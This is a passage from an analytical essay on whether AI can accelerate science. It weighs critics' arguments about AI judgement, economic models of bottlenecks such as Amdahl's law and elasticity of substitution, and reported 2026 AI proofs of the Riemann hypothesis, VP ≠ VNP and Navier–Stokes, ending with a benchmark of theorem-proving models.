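Bisht, Kumar and colleagues make a less philosophical case in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (May 2026). They accept that AI is already a useful collaborator, but deny that current AI scientists can run whole projects in the natural sciences alone. Their running example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid electrolyte in batteries. The goals of this search look settled, but somebody still has to judge whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is holding the field back.

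One of their worries is the McNamara fallacy, which is to measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues, who studied 41.3 million papers and found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics that scientists studied by 4.6%. This supports the worry that AI tools draw researchers towards fields with plenty of data, but because the study covers people using AI, it doesn't show which topics an AI would choose if it set the agenda itself.

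Bisht and colleagues also worry that published papers leave out tacit knowledge and failed experiments. They cite chemists whose model, trained on unpublished failed experiments, did better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds of a certain type. Toniato and colleagues started with a model that predicted the outcomes of a family of reactions with 52.9% accuracy. Training it on 22 successful reactions alone raised this to 54.9%, and adding 748 artificial examples of failure, with a different training method, raised it to 58.6%. These studies show that failures are valuable and that a model can learn from them once somebody supplies them.

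Preference training, which shapes a model using people's choices between answers, may make hypotheses more alike, because people tend to favour familiar ideas. Bisht and colleagues measured how similar models' hypotheses are by giving 12 models from four companies 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asking each model for a new hypothesis ten times per paper. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. For the materials papers, pairs from the same model averaged 0.72, and pairs from different companies' models averaged 0.64. By another measure, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct hypotheses, compared with 3.6 for ten answers from ten models. A laboratory that consults several companies' models therefore gets little more variety than one that asks the same model repeatedly.

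The experiment doesn't show that preference training is the cause, because the researchers did not test the same models before that training. They also had no human comparison. They told the models to start from a gap stated in the paper, which would push human scientists towards similar answers too.

Finally, Bisht and colleagues argue that common tests of scientific ability measure the wrong thing. They cite models that got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. Many tests also ask for a single answer, whereas an investigation can last for months and change direction. They also cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. The ability of the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the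 explained variation in success, and the software around it for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues infer from this that improving that software will not fix the problem. But judging by the same figures, a better model might, which weakens their claim that scale won't be enough.

They don't dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, because Lean and similar programs check a proof within seconds, whereas making a new battery material can take months. For the natural sciences, they propose filming laboratory work, using simulators to grade models in training, and registering every AI-generated hypothesis publicly before anyone tests it, so that failures stay on record. They say AI scientists are possible, so their objection is to how developers build them now.

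### Working inside a given problem

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, a September paper, describe the limit more abstractly. They write the task that people give a model as:

Q = (P, R, G, T, V)

Present models can search very skilfully for an answer when the problem, the variables and concepts that represent it, the goal, the tools and the method of evaluation are already set. They are much weaker when progress requires changing these.

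If an AI had studied ulcers around 1980 using a representation R that included acid, diet and stress but not bacteria, it could have tested every combination of the three without finding the main cause. More computing power or more hypotheses from the same variables wouldn't have helped. As Yang and colleagues put it, "A fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits." Scientists can also get stuck when two explanations predict the same result in every experiment they can run. They then need a new kind of measurement, because more hypotheses won't show which explanation is right.

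Proponents of this view think present systems lack three abilities that science needs. The first is deciding which anomaly deserves study. The second is devising the variables needed to state rival explanations. The third is choosing an experiment that separates those explanations, then working out whether a surprising result reflects a problem with the theory, the instrument or the way someone carried out the procedure.

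Yang and colleagues' evidence for this is mostly conceptual, and their main case study, GALILEO, partly counts against it. GALILEO designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible drugs. Robots made and tested its designs over five rounds, and in the fourth GALILEO returned to types of design it had abandoned. Further experiments changed the working explanation of how one peptide acts, from general damage to cell membranes to a more specific effect on the cell's chemistry. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the field, the type of molecule and the scientific goals were largely fixed in advance, and that people could still carry out the specialised tests. So GALILEO revised its hypotheses and its choice of experiments, but not the overall problem. The researchers are also looking for partners to work on discovery systems, so they have an interest in presenting the gap as real and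 closable.

The argument clearly applies to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, but less clearly to a language model, whose representation, R, is language itself. A model can propose that bacteria cause ulcers even if its instructions mention only acid, because it has words for both. Only a cause that nobody has words for would lie outside R, which is the case that concerns Collins. For causes that people can already describe, it is still uncertain whether a model would propose the right one and pursue it when its instructions direct it to another.

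### What would refute these arguments

Wolf, Collins, Bisht and Yang all describe limits that different training, data or design might remove. But *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, calls language models "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that scientific invention requires. Abduction means inventing a cause to explain a surprising result, whereas deduction works out what follows from a rule and induction finds patterns in many cases. AI coding tools do something like abduction whenever they trace an unexpected error to its source, so the claim can only be true of new kinds of cause, such as Einstein's explanation of gravity. Even then, the limit would apply to language models, not to all AI. The Decoder reports one suggested solution, which is to give an AI simulated worlds where it could run experiments such as cutting a lift's cable.

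None of these arguments rules out AI's successes so far, because their proponents exempt cases in which people had already stated the problem and agreed on a test. An exemption is convincing if it is made before the success, as Wolf's was for elegant proofs. Collins's exemption for closed spaces is easier to extend afterwards. CRISPR gene editing, which Wolf treats as a model of revolutionary thinking, came out of molecular biology, which Collins considers settled enough for machines. If an AI had invented it, Wolf would have had to admit he was wrong, while Collins could have said the space was closed.

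To avoid this, the critics would have to agree in advance on what counts. The following results would be hard for them to explain away.

| Argument | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Wolf | A model that knows nothing of a major discovery doubts the right assumption and asks the question that led to it |
| Collins | Scientists in an unsettled field adopt a concept that a model introduced to describe something nobody had foreseen |
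| Bisht and colleagues | An AI scientist of the present design chooses a problem in a laboratory science, abandons a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, and reaches a result that specialists use |
| Yang and colleagues | A present model rejects the variables or the measure of success that people gave it, and its replacement leads to a prediction that experiments confirm |

Wolf proposes the first of these tests himself and admits it is difficult to run because developers train most models on nearly everything people have written. A model trained only on texts from before 1905 could not have read about relativity, but it would have far less text to learn from than today's models, so its failure would prove little.

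RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicts that the disagreement will last. Researchers differ about which results are important, and it's hard to assign credit for an idea that a scientist and a model have passed back and forth many times. Yang and colleagues recommend recording every step of a project, including each human correction, so that nobody credits the model with a decisive change that a person made.

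## The case that experiments and institutions set the pace

Even if AI had all the judgement that Wolf and Collins say it lacks, growing cells and recruiting patients for clinical trials would still take time. Some researchers therefore think AI's uneven ability matters less than the slow stages of research. They disagree with the optimists largely about how far a great deal of fast thinking can make up for slow experiments and institutions.

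### Thinking and waiting

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised people who expected a superhuman AI to transform the world within days. In one scenario he discussed, the AI learns to design proteins in a few hours and emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced technology. Kelly thought "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading everything written about cells, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. It has to come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years.

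Kelly went too far when he wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein explained the difference with general relativity, using measurements that were decades old. Existing data may contain many more discoveries of this kind. But Kelly's argument holds for questions that existing data can't answer. He also expected AI to speed up science, though not overnight.

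Scientists can replace some experiments with computer simulations. Kelly answered that they must still check each simulation against the real process, which takes as long as that process does. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram describes a more basic obstacle. He argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out the result without going through all the steps.

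His simplest examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. In rule 30, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, unless the cell and its right neighbour are both white, in which case it copies the left neighbour. This simple rule produces a pattern that looks partly random. To see whether AI could find shortcuts, Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton to continue each pattern from its first half. The network usually got simple patterns right and the details of complicated ones wrong. It had only about 800,000 parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

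Wolfram's argument is mainly theoretical, and it supports Kelly less than it first appears to. Even if a process has no shortcuts, a computer may be able to run through its steps faster than nature does. Weather forecasters, for example, simulate the next ten days in a few hours. Scientists also rarely need every detail. Wolfram says that irreducible processes always have "pockets" of behaviour that people can predict with little effort, that science has mostly studied these pockets, and that AI could help find more. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will ever finish science, but AI could still make rapid progress for a long time.

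### The arithmetic of slow stages

Many delays in research come from institutions and the time experiments take, not from the complexity of nature. In his 2026 essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman points out that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in some studies the mice then have to grow old. Researchers also wait for ethics committees, for lawyers to agree on how universities may share data, and for journals to find reviewers. Blekhman thinks AI currently shortens almost none of these delays.

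He uses a rule from engineering, Amdahl's law, to show how much these delays matter. Suppose AI makes a share p of a project's time s times faster. The rest of the project still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the accelerated part takes p/s, so the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of project time that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
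|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

Blekhman gives the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

The discovery of the cause of stomach ulcers gives a rough idea of p in a real case. Five years passed between Warren's first sighting of the bacteria and Marshall's experiment on himself, and ten more before the American panel recommended antibiotics. If an AI had done the first five years' work instantly, the process would have taken ten years instead of 15, making it 1.5 times as fast. Researchers used some of those ten years to run the trials that convinced their colleagues, so the time was not all delay.

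The table also shows that AI's gaps still matter on this view, because any stage AI can't do remains slow. If AI already does half of a project ten times faster, doing that half 100 times faster only raises the overall speedup from a factor of 1.82 to 1.98. Extending AI to 90% of the project, still at ten times the speed, raises it to 5.26. An AI that keeps getting better at mathematics and programming therefore helps most sciences much less than one that becomes moderately good at the remaining tasks.

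### How far thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, a scientist who thinks harder may need fewer experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function. Let x be the amount of thinking, y the amount of experimental work and Y the scientific output, with all three starting at 1. If the two inputs have equal weight, then:

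Y = (0.5·x^ρ + 0.5·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens with 100 times as much thinking and the same amount of experimental work.

| Value of ρ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the inputs replace each other fully) | 50.5 | none |
| approaching 0 | 10 | none |
| −0.15 | 6.8 | 102 |
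| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −2.33 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| approaching −∞ (the scarcer input decides everything) | 1 | 1 |

When ρ is −1, the function gives the same answer as Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. Much of the dispute about AI and science is about the value of ρ, although few of the people involved describe it that way. A century of progress in a decade would require ρ to be close to zero or higher, at least if thinking and experiments have similar weight.

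In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the American economy with a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.33. They base this on estimates of how easily machines replace workers, including a review that found an average elasticity of 0.3 and newer studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks because, in their model, tasks replace each other less easily than machines replace workers.

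They also cite spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have shifted more of their spending to it as it became cheaper.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, automation speeds up research as well as production. If AI continues past patterns of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

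Other estimates allow for much faster progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15, which limits progress to between about 2 and 100 times its present speed. Davidson doubts that even this range applies to AI research, his main subject. The estimates often come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply the supply of thinking by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not cleverer ones. And they tend to cover short periods, while over longer ones firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, which brings ρ closer to 0.

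These are good reasons to be cautious about the low estimates, but they don't establish a high value of ρ for the natural sciences. Reorganising a software team may take weeks, while a hospital that wants to run trials differently needs new staff, new contracts and permission. Measuring ρ in research is also hard. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that computing power and researchers replace each other easily under one set of assumptions and hardly at all under another.

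AI that excels mainly at technical problems is probably much more valuable in some fields than in others. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts software, where AI can run thousands of tests entirely on a computer, with drug discovery and chip design, where testing is physical.

### When more research slows science down

In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they cite, progress has stayed level or slowed. Smith blames falling research productivity on problems that AI could relieve, such as a shortage of talent. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growing number of papers is part of the cause, in which case AI would add to the problem.

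Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so as a field publishes more, they increasingly read and cite well-known papers and overlook unusual ideas. Universities also tend to reward scientists for the number of papers they publish, which encourages safe projects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

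Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of a slowdown is suggestive. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 this had fallen to 50%. Important discoveries may have become rarer, or committees may have a longer backlog of deserving work. Another study found that a falling share of papers is "disruptive", meaning that later papers cite them without also citing the work they built on. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this measure does not count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive.

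Errors are another possible source of delay. Reviewers seldom check the code behind a paper, and often can't. In one study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, 93% never did. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that mistakes in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots arrived. AI can help find such mistakes, as they note, but journals and universities would have to reward people for looking.

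They also worry that solving problems could reduce scientists' understanding of them. The mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. Students then began to avoid the subject, though many interesting questions remained. His papers were hard to follow, and newcomers could no longer make their names by proving the best-known theorems. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once if scientists keep earning credit mainly for solutions.

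A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discusses the AI of 2025, whereas the company leaders it criticises were predicting what much more capable systems would do. The objection is fair when applied to the points about errors, since better models make fewer errors and catch more. It is less convincing when applied to scientists' attention, because better models would also write more papers. However, if AI systems also do most of the reading, human attention may no longer determine which ideas a field takes up.

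In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) of Hugging Face focus more on how scientists organise their work. They say AI has helped most in fields with good data and well-coordinated communities. In many other fields, laboratories keep their data in incompatible formats, and universities give little credit to the people who organise it. A good data set can remain useful for decades, while most AI models are soon out of date. Channing and Ghosh credit AlphaFold partly to CASP, the protein prediction contest, whose organisers had given a whole community one clear problem and a consistent way to grade the answers.

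This argument partly supports the view that technical ability is enough, since it implies other fields could prepare their problems for AI as CASP did. But somebody has to persuade competing laboratories to share data and agree on a test. Researchers also still have to do the physical work, however good the predictions are. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and Channing and Ghosh report that outside researchers have made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. Nobody needs to make all of them, so the ratio exaggerates the problem, but chemists have far more candidates than they can try.

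### Ways around the slow stages

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They accept that clinical trials, which take years, may hold back new medicines more than drug discovery does. But they call this only the "starting point", and complain that people often stop thinking once they have identified a slow stage. They want to know what prevents drug developers from testing more on computers and how regulators could work differently. Their article announced a research organisation, STABL, to study such obstacles.

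Covid vaccines show how much institutions can shorten a slow stage. In January 2020, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved those two days. Testing and authorisation took another 11 months, whereas a new vaccine usually takes around ten years. Companies overlapped trial phases, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. But the circumstances were unusual, because the virus was so common that enough volunteers caught it within months, and scientists had already spent years studying related viruses.

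Blekhman describes a smaller example. Capable, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2026 that its laboratory could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It had built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its experiments in advance and put veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits these changes, not the AI, for the speed. But a fast laboratory is worth more to a company with an AI that supplies designs, so better AI may be one reason companies pay to remove other delays. The data also come from cells and mice, an early stage of drug development, and the company would still have to run trials in patients.

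Laboratories can also move money from the stages that AI has made cheap to the ones that remain slow. The Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this with three main quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest (set by a parameter, ρ). Suppose that AI can do half the tasks, that it initially costs the same as people, and that ρ is −1. If AI then becomes 100 times as productive and the laboratory doesn't change its spending, output rises 1.98 times. If the laboratory moves money until about 91% of its budget goes to the tasks that AI can't do, output rises 3.3 times. With an infinitely productive AI, moving money raises the limit on output from 2 times its original level to 4 times.

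In Jones's model, further improvements in AI bring little once AI's share of the research budget is small. Making AI 1% more productive speeds up research by 1% multiplied by that share, so the gain is 0.5% at first but only 0.09% once the share has fallen to 9%. The model also assumes that more money always gets more of the slow work done. A laboratory can pay for more technicians and more mice, but spending more won't make the mice age faster.

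A lab can study several groups of mice at once. Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many a scientist can run. If AI halves the work each project requires of her, she can run twice as many, even if each still takes five years. But running projects in parallel requires enough money, equipment and patients, and it doesn't help when scientists need the result of one experiment to design the next.

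Choosing experiments better is the reply that depends most on what AI itself can do. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe scientific productivity as the product of four factors:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

Here α is a team's productivity in finding questions, β is its productivity in finding ideas, γ is the chance that a design succeeds when tested, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. A laboratory that runs 12 tests a year, each with a 1% chance of success, needs 100 tests on average, which take a little over eight years. If AI raises the chance to 10%, the laboratory needs an average of ten tests, which take ten months. Running the original tests ten times faster would save the same amount of time.

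Because the factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in any one of them makes science ten times as productive, however slow the others are. This is far more optimistic than Amdahl's law, but the gains are limited because the chance of success can't exceed 100% and even a perfect design needs at least one test. Better choices help most in fields where researchers now run many failed tests for each success, and least where a single test takes most of the time.

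An AI's ranking of candidates may not improve the odds of success. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested checking this by testing only two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and comparing how often they succeed. If the low-ranked candidates succeed just as often, the ranking has saved no experiments.

Simulation could make some tests unnecessary. Kelly was right that scientists must check a simulation against reality, but they may be able to reuse it thousands of times afterwards. It could still give wrong answers about cases unlike those they checked. Channing and Ghosh cite a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately but had not learned the correct force of gravity. Such a model may do well on familiar orbits but fail on a new arrangement of planets. A simulated patient could mislead doctors in the same way.

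Drug developers already use shortcuts that can mislead them. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, they may have to follow thousands of people for years, but they can measure its effect on cholesterol within weeks. Cholesterol is a useful substitute because long studies had already linked it to heart disease. Even so, in 2006 Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, a drug that improved patients' cholesterol levels, after a trial of about 15,000 people found more deaths among those taking it.

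## What AI proofs in mathematics and computer science show

Mathematicians don't have to grow cells or recruit patients, and a computer can check a finished proof. So if technical ability alone can move a field forward, it should do so first in mathematics and theoretical computer science. AI solved several famous problems in these fields in the autumn of 2026, and the proofs are the best evidence so far for this view. What they imply about judgement depends on how much people contributed to each one.

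### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula estimates how many there are below any limit. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, amounts to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is one million when the limit is one trillion.

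On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He chose the problem himself and had planned to work on it since his student days. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude towards the matching situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

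Alpöge gave one example of what Claude added. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method needs a function that is zero many times over at the same point, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of √X operations for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 operations when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He has also said that he knew little about the area the argument had moved into, so he probably didn't supply the idea himself. But this is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

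Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after volunteers confirmed that the hypothesis was correctly stated in Lean, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Anthropic employees and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

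Understanding the proof is taking longer. Reading all 17 million lines at an ordinary pace would take more than 13 working years, according to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026). The short version would take about 16 working days, though a reader could finish it without learning why the proof works. Rubinstein is using AI tools to write a guide for mathematicians, but the second draft has 265 pages and still depends on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. A year before the announcement, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof, because the purpose of a proof is understanding (quoted in Cutts, 2026).

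Mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis in their own work, so it is hard to agree with Ellenberg that such a proof is no proof. But he does identify a slow stage in a field that seemed to have none. If mathematicians need months to extract the ideas from each AI proof, they will learn from these proofs much more slowly than AI can produce them.

### Three results in computer science

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a matrix, or square table of numbers. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With 20 rows, each quantity has about 2.4 billion billion terms. A computer can still find the determinant quickly, because the minus signs make shortcuts possible. Valiant conjectured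 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains Anthropic's result. For a matrix with n rows, the permanent takes at least this many steps, where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2:

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

If c were 1, this bound would equal n² for 256 rows, n³ for about 134 million rows and n⁴ for 2⁶⁴ rows. The power keeps rising, so no fixed power of n is enough, which is what Valiant conjectured. But it rises very slowly, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true difficulty could be far greater than the bound. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is a little weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

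Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Lean has verified both proofs. How much people guided the models is less clear than in Alpöge's case. The different bounds suggest that the companies did not simply find the same argument, and a lucky guess by one model is unlikely to explain two successes within hours.

In October, OpenAI published a method for multiplying two very large matrices with n rows in about n^2.25 operations, and outside researchers have since proved the result independently. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do substantially better, along with a Lean version of the result. The method that students learn takes about n³ operations, and decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. For 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, n³ is a trillion operations, n^2.37 is about 3 billion and n^2.25 is 1 billion. The constant factors matter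 in practice, and they were so large in earlier record-setting methods that nobody used those methods. Andreas Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

The third result is an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which can be pictured as connecting a group of towns with as little cable as possible. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method that makes no random choices and whose running time is proportional to the number of possible links. Computer scientists had wanted one for decades. The practical gain is small, because they already had an equally fast method that uses random choices, and in 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close to that speed without them. Aaronson quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated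 by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves. Their testimony is unusually strong because researchers rarely have a reason to understate their own part in a discovery.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

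OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of them, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI had not picked out Navier–Stokes as especially promising. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

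Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, objected to how OpenAI's proof came about. He and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from both companies' models. They studied fluids under a smooth outside force, an approach that Buckmaster credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's proof also uses such a force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first prompted its model after hearing about his progress, and he asked whether it had trained the model on drafts he had entered into its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Popular AI (2026) knew of no evidence that the drafts had trained the model, but noted in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data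 from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The proof stands, and the dispute is about credit and where the ideas came from. The Clay Institute has not awarded the prize, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster presented a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the day of the Riemann announcement.

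The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore poor evidence about whether AI can choose problems and approaches well. A rumour that a problem has been solved is valuable because it means that a solution is within reach. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's model also learned from published work which approach to take. If it did, people had already made two of the most important decisions, which problem to work on and how to approach it. If it found the approach on its own, it made the second decision itself in less than four days.

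### Whether finding a proof takes judgement

Terence Tao said in a March interview, quoted by Williams, that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. If that expectation was right, Alpöge and Claude found one or the other.

A simple calculation also suggests that blind search can't explain these proofs. Even with only two options at each line, there would be 2^76,000 possible proofs of 76,000 lines, far more than any computer could try. A model must have some sense of which approaches are promising long before it has a proof. Claude's suggestion about the chain of theta lifts looks like an example. This sense is a kind of research taste, but it is unusually easy to acquire in mathematics, where a model can find out within hours whether an approach has worked.

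Famous successes can give a misleading impression of this ability, since companies announce the problems their models solve and say less about the others. In September OpenAI's model attempted every open Millennium problem and solved one. The Riemann proof is less open to this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Shortly before the proof, one group of forecasters gave only a 10% probability that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. P versus NP, the harder relative of Valiant's conjecture, is still open. Fortnow tells anyone expecting AI to settle it soon "don't hold your breath" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

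The proofs count against one of Thomas Wolf's predictions, that AI would produce "yes-men" who never doubt what their field believes. The matrix exponent was not the value that many researchers expected. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be the same distance apart, and Anthropic credits Claude Fable 5 with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. But doubting accepted beliefs is easy in mathematics, because a laboratory can ask some copies of a model to prove a statement and others to refute it, then keep whichever argument passes checking.

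### What TCS-Bench measured

*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 300 theorems from papers presented at three leading theoretical computer science conferences between 2020 and 2026. This benchmark gives a more representative picture than a few famous problems do. Each model received a statement to prove, along with the definitions and earlier results it needed, but had no internet access. The researchers made some tasks harder by removing intermediate results, which the model then had to find and prove itself.

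| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68% |
| Colosseum (two Gemini models combined) | 71% |

Opus 5 reached its output limit in 162 of the 300 tasks. It proved about 71% of the theorems in the other tasks, although those may have been easier. The grading was also imperfect. A cheaper Gemini model graded each proof four times, and a proof passed if the model accepted it at least three times. This procedure agreed with human experts in just over 90% of cases. If the grader misjudged a tenth of the bad proofs and a tenth of the good ones, GPT-5.6 Pro's true score would be about 73%. Some of the models' training data may also have included the published proofs.

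Colosseum, Google's system for searching for proofs, solved 162 problems with one Gemini model and 165 with another. Both models solved 110 of the same problems, so together they solved 217. To choose between their answers, the system had the second model critique the first model's proof eight times, and submitted that proof if more than half of the verdicts were favourable. This produced 213 correct answers. Paparas and colleagues found that a model is poor at judging its own proofs but competent at judging another model's. This suggests that combining systems may make up for weak judgement, at least for proofs, which are either right or wrong.

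The researchers concluded that current models may face "fundamental limitations" in building long arguments. But the scores they reported range from 30% to 71%, which is little evidence of a common ceiling, and AI proved VP ≠ VNP three months later. A more lasting limit of the benchmark is that people had already judged all 300 theorems worth proving.

### Conjectures and definitions made by AI

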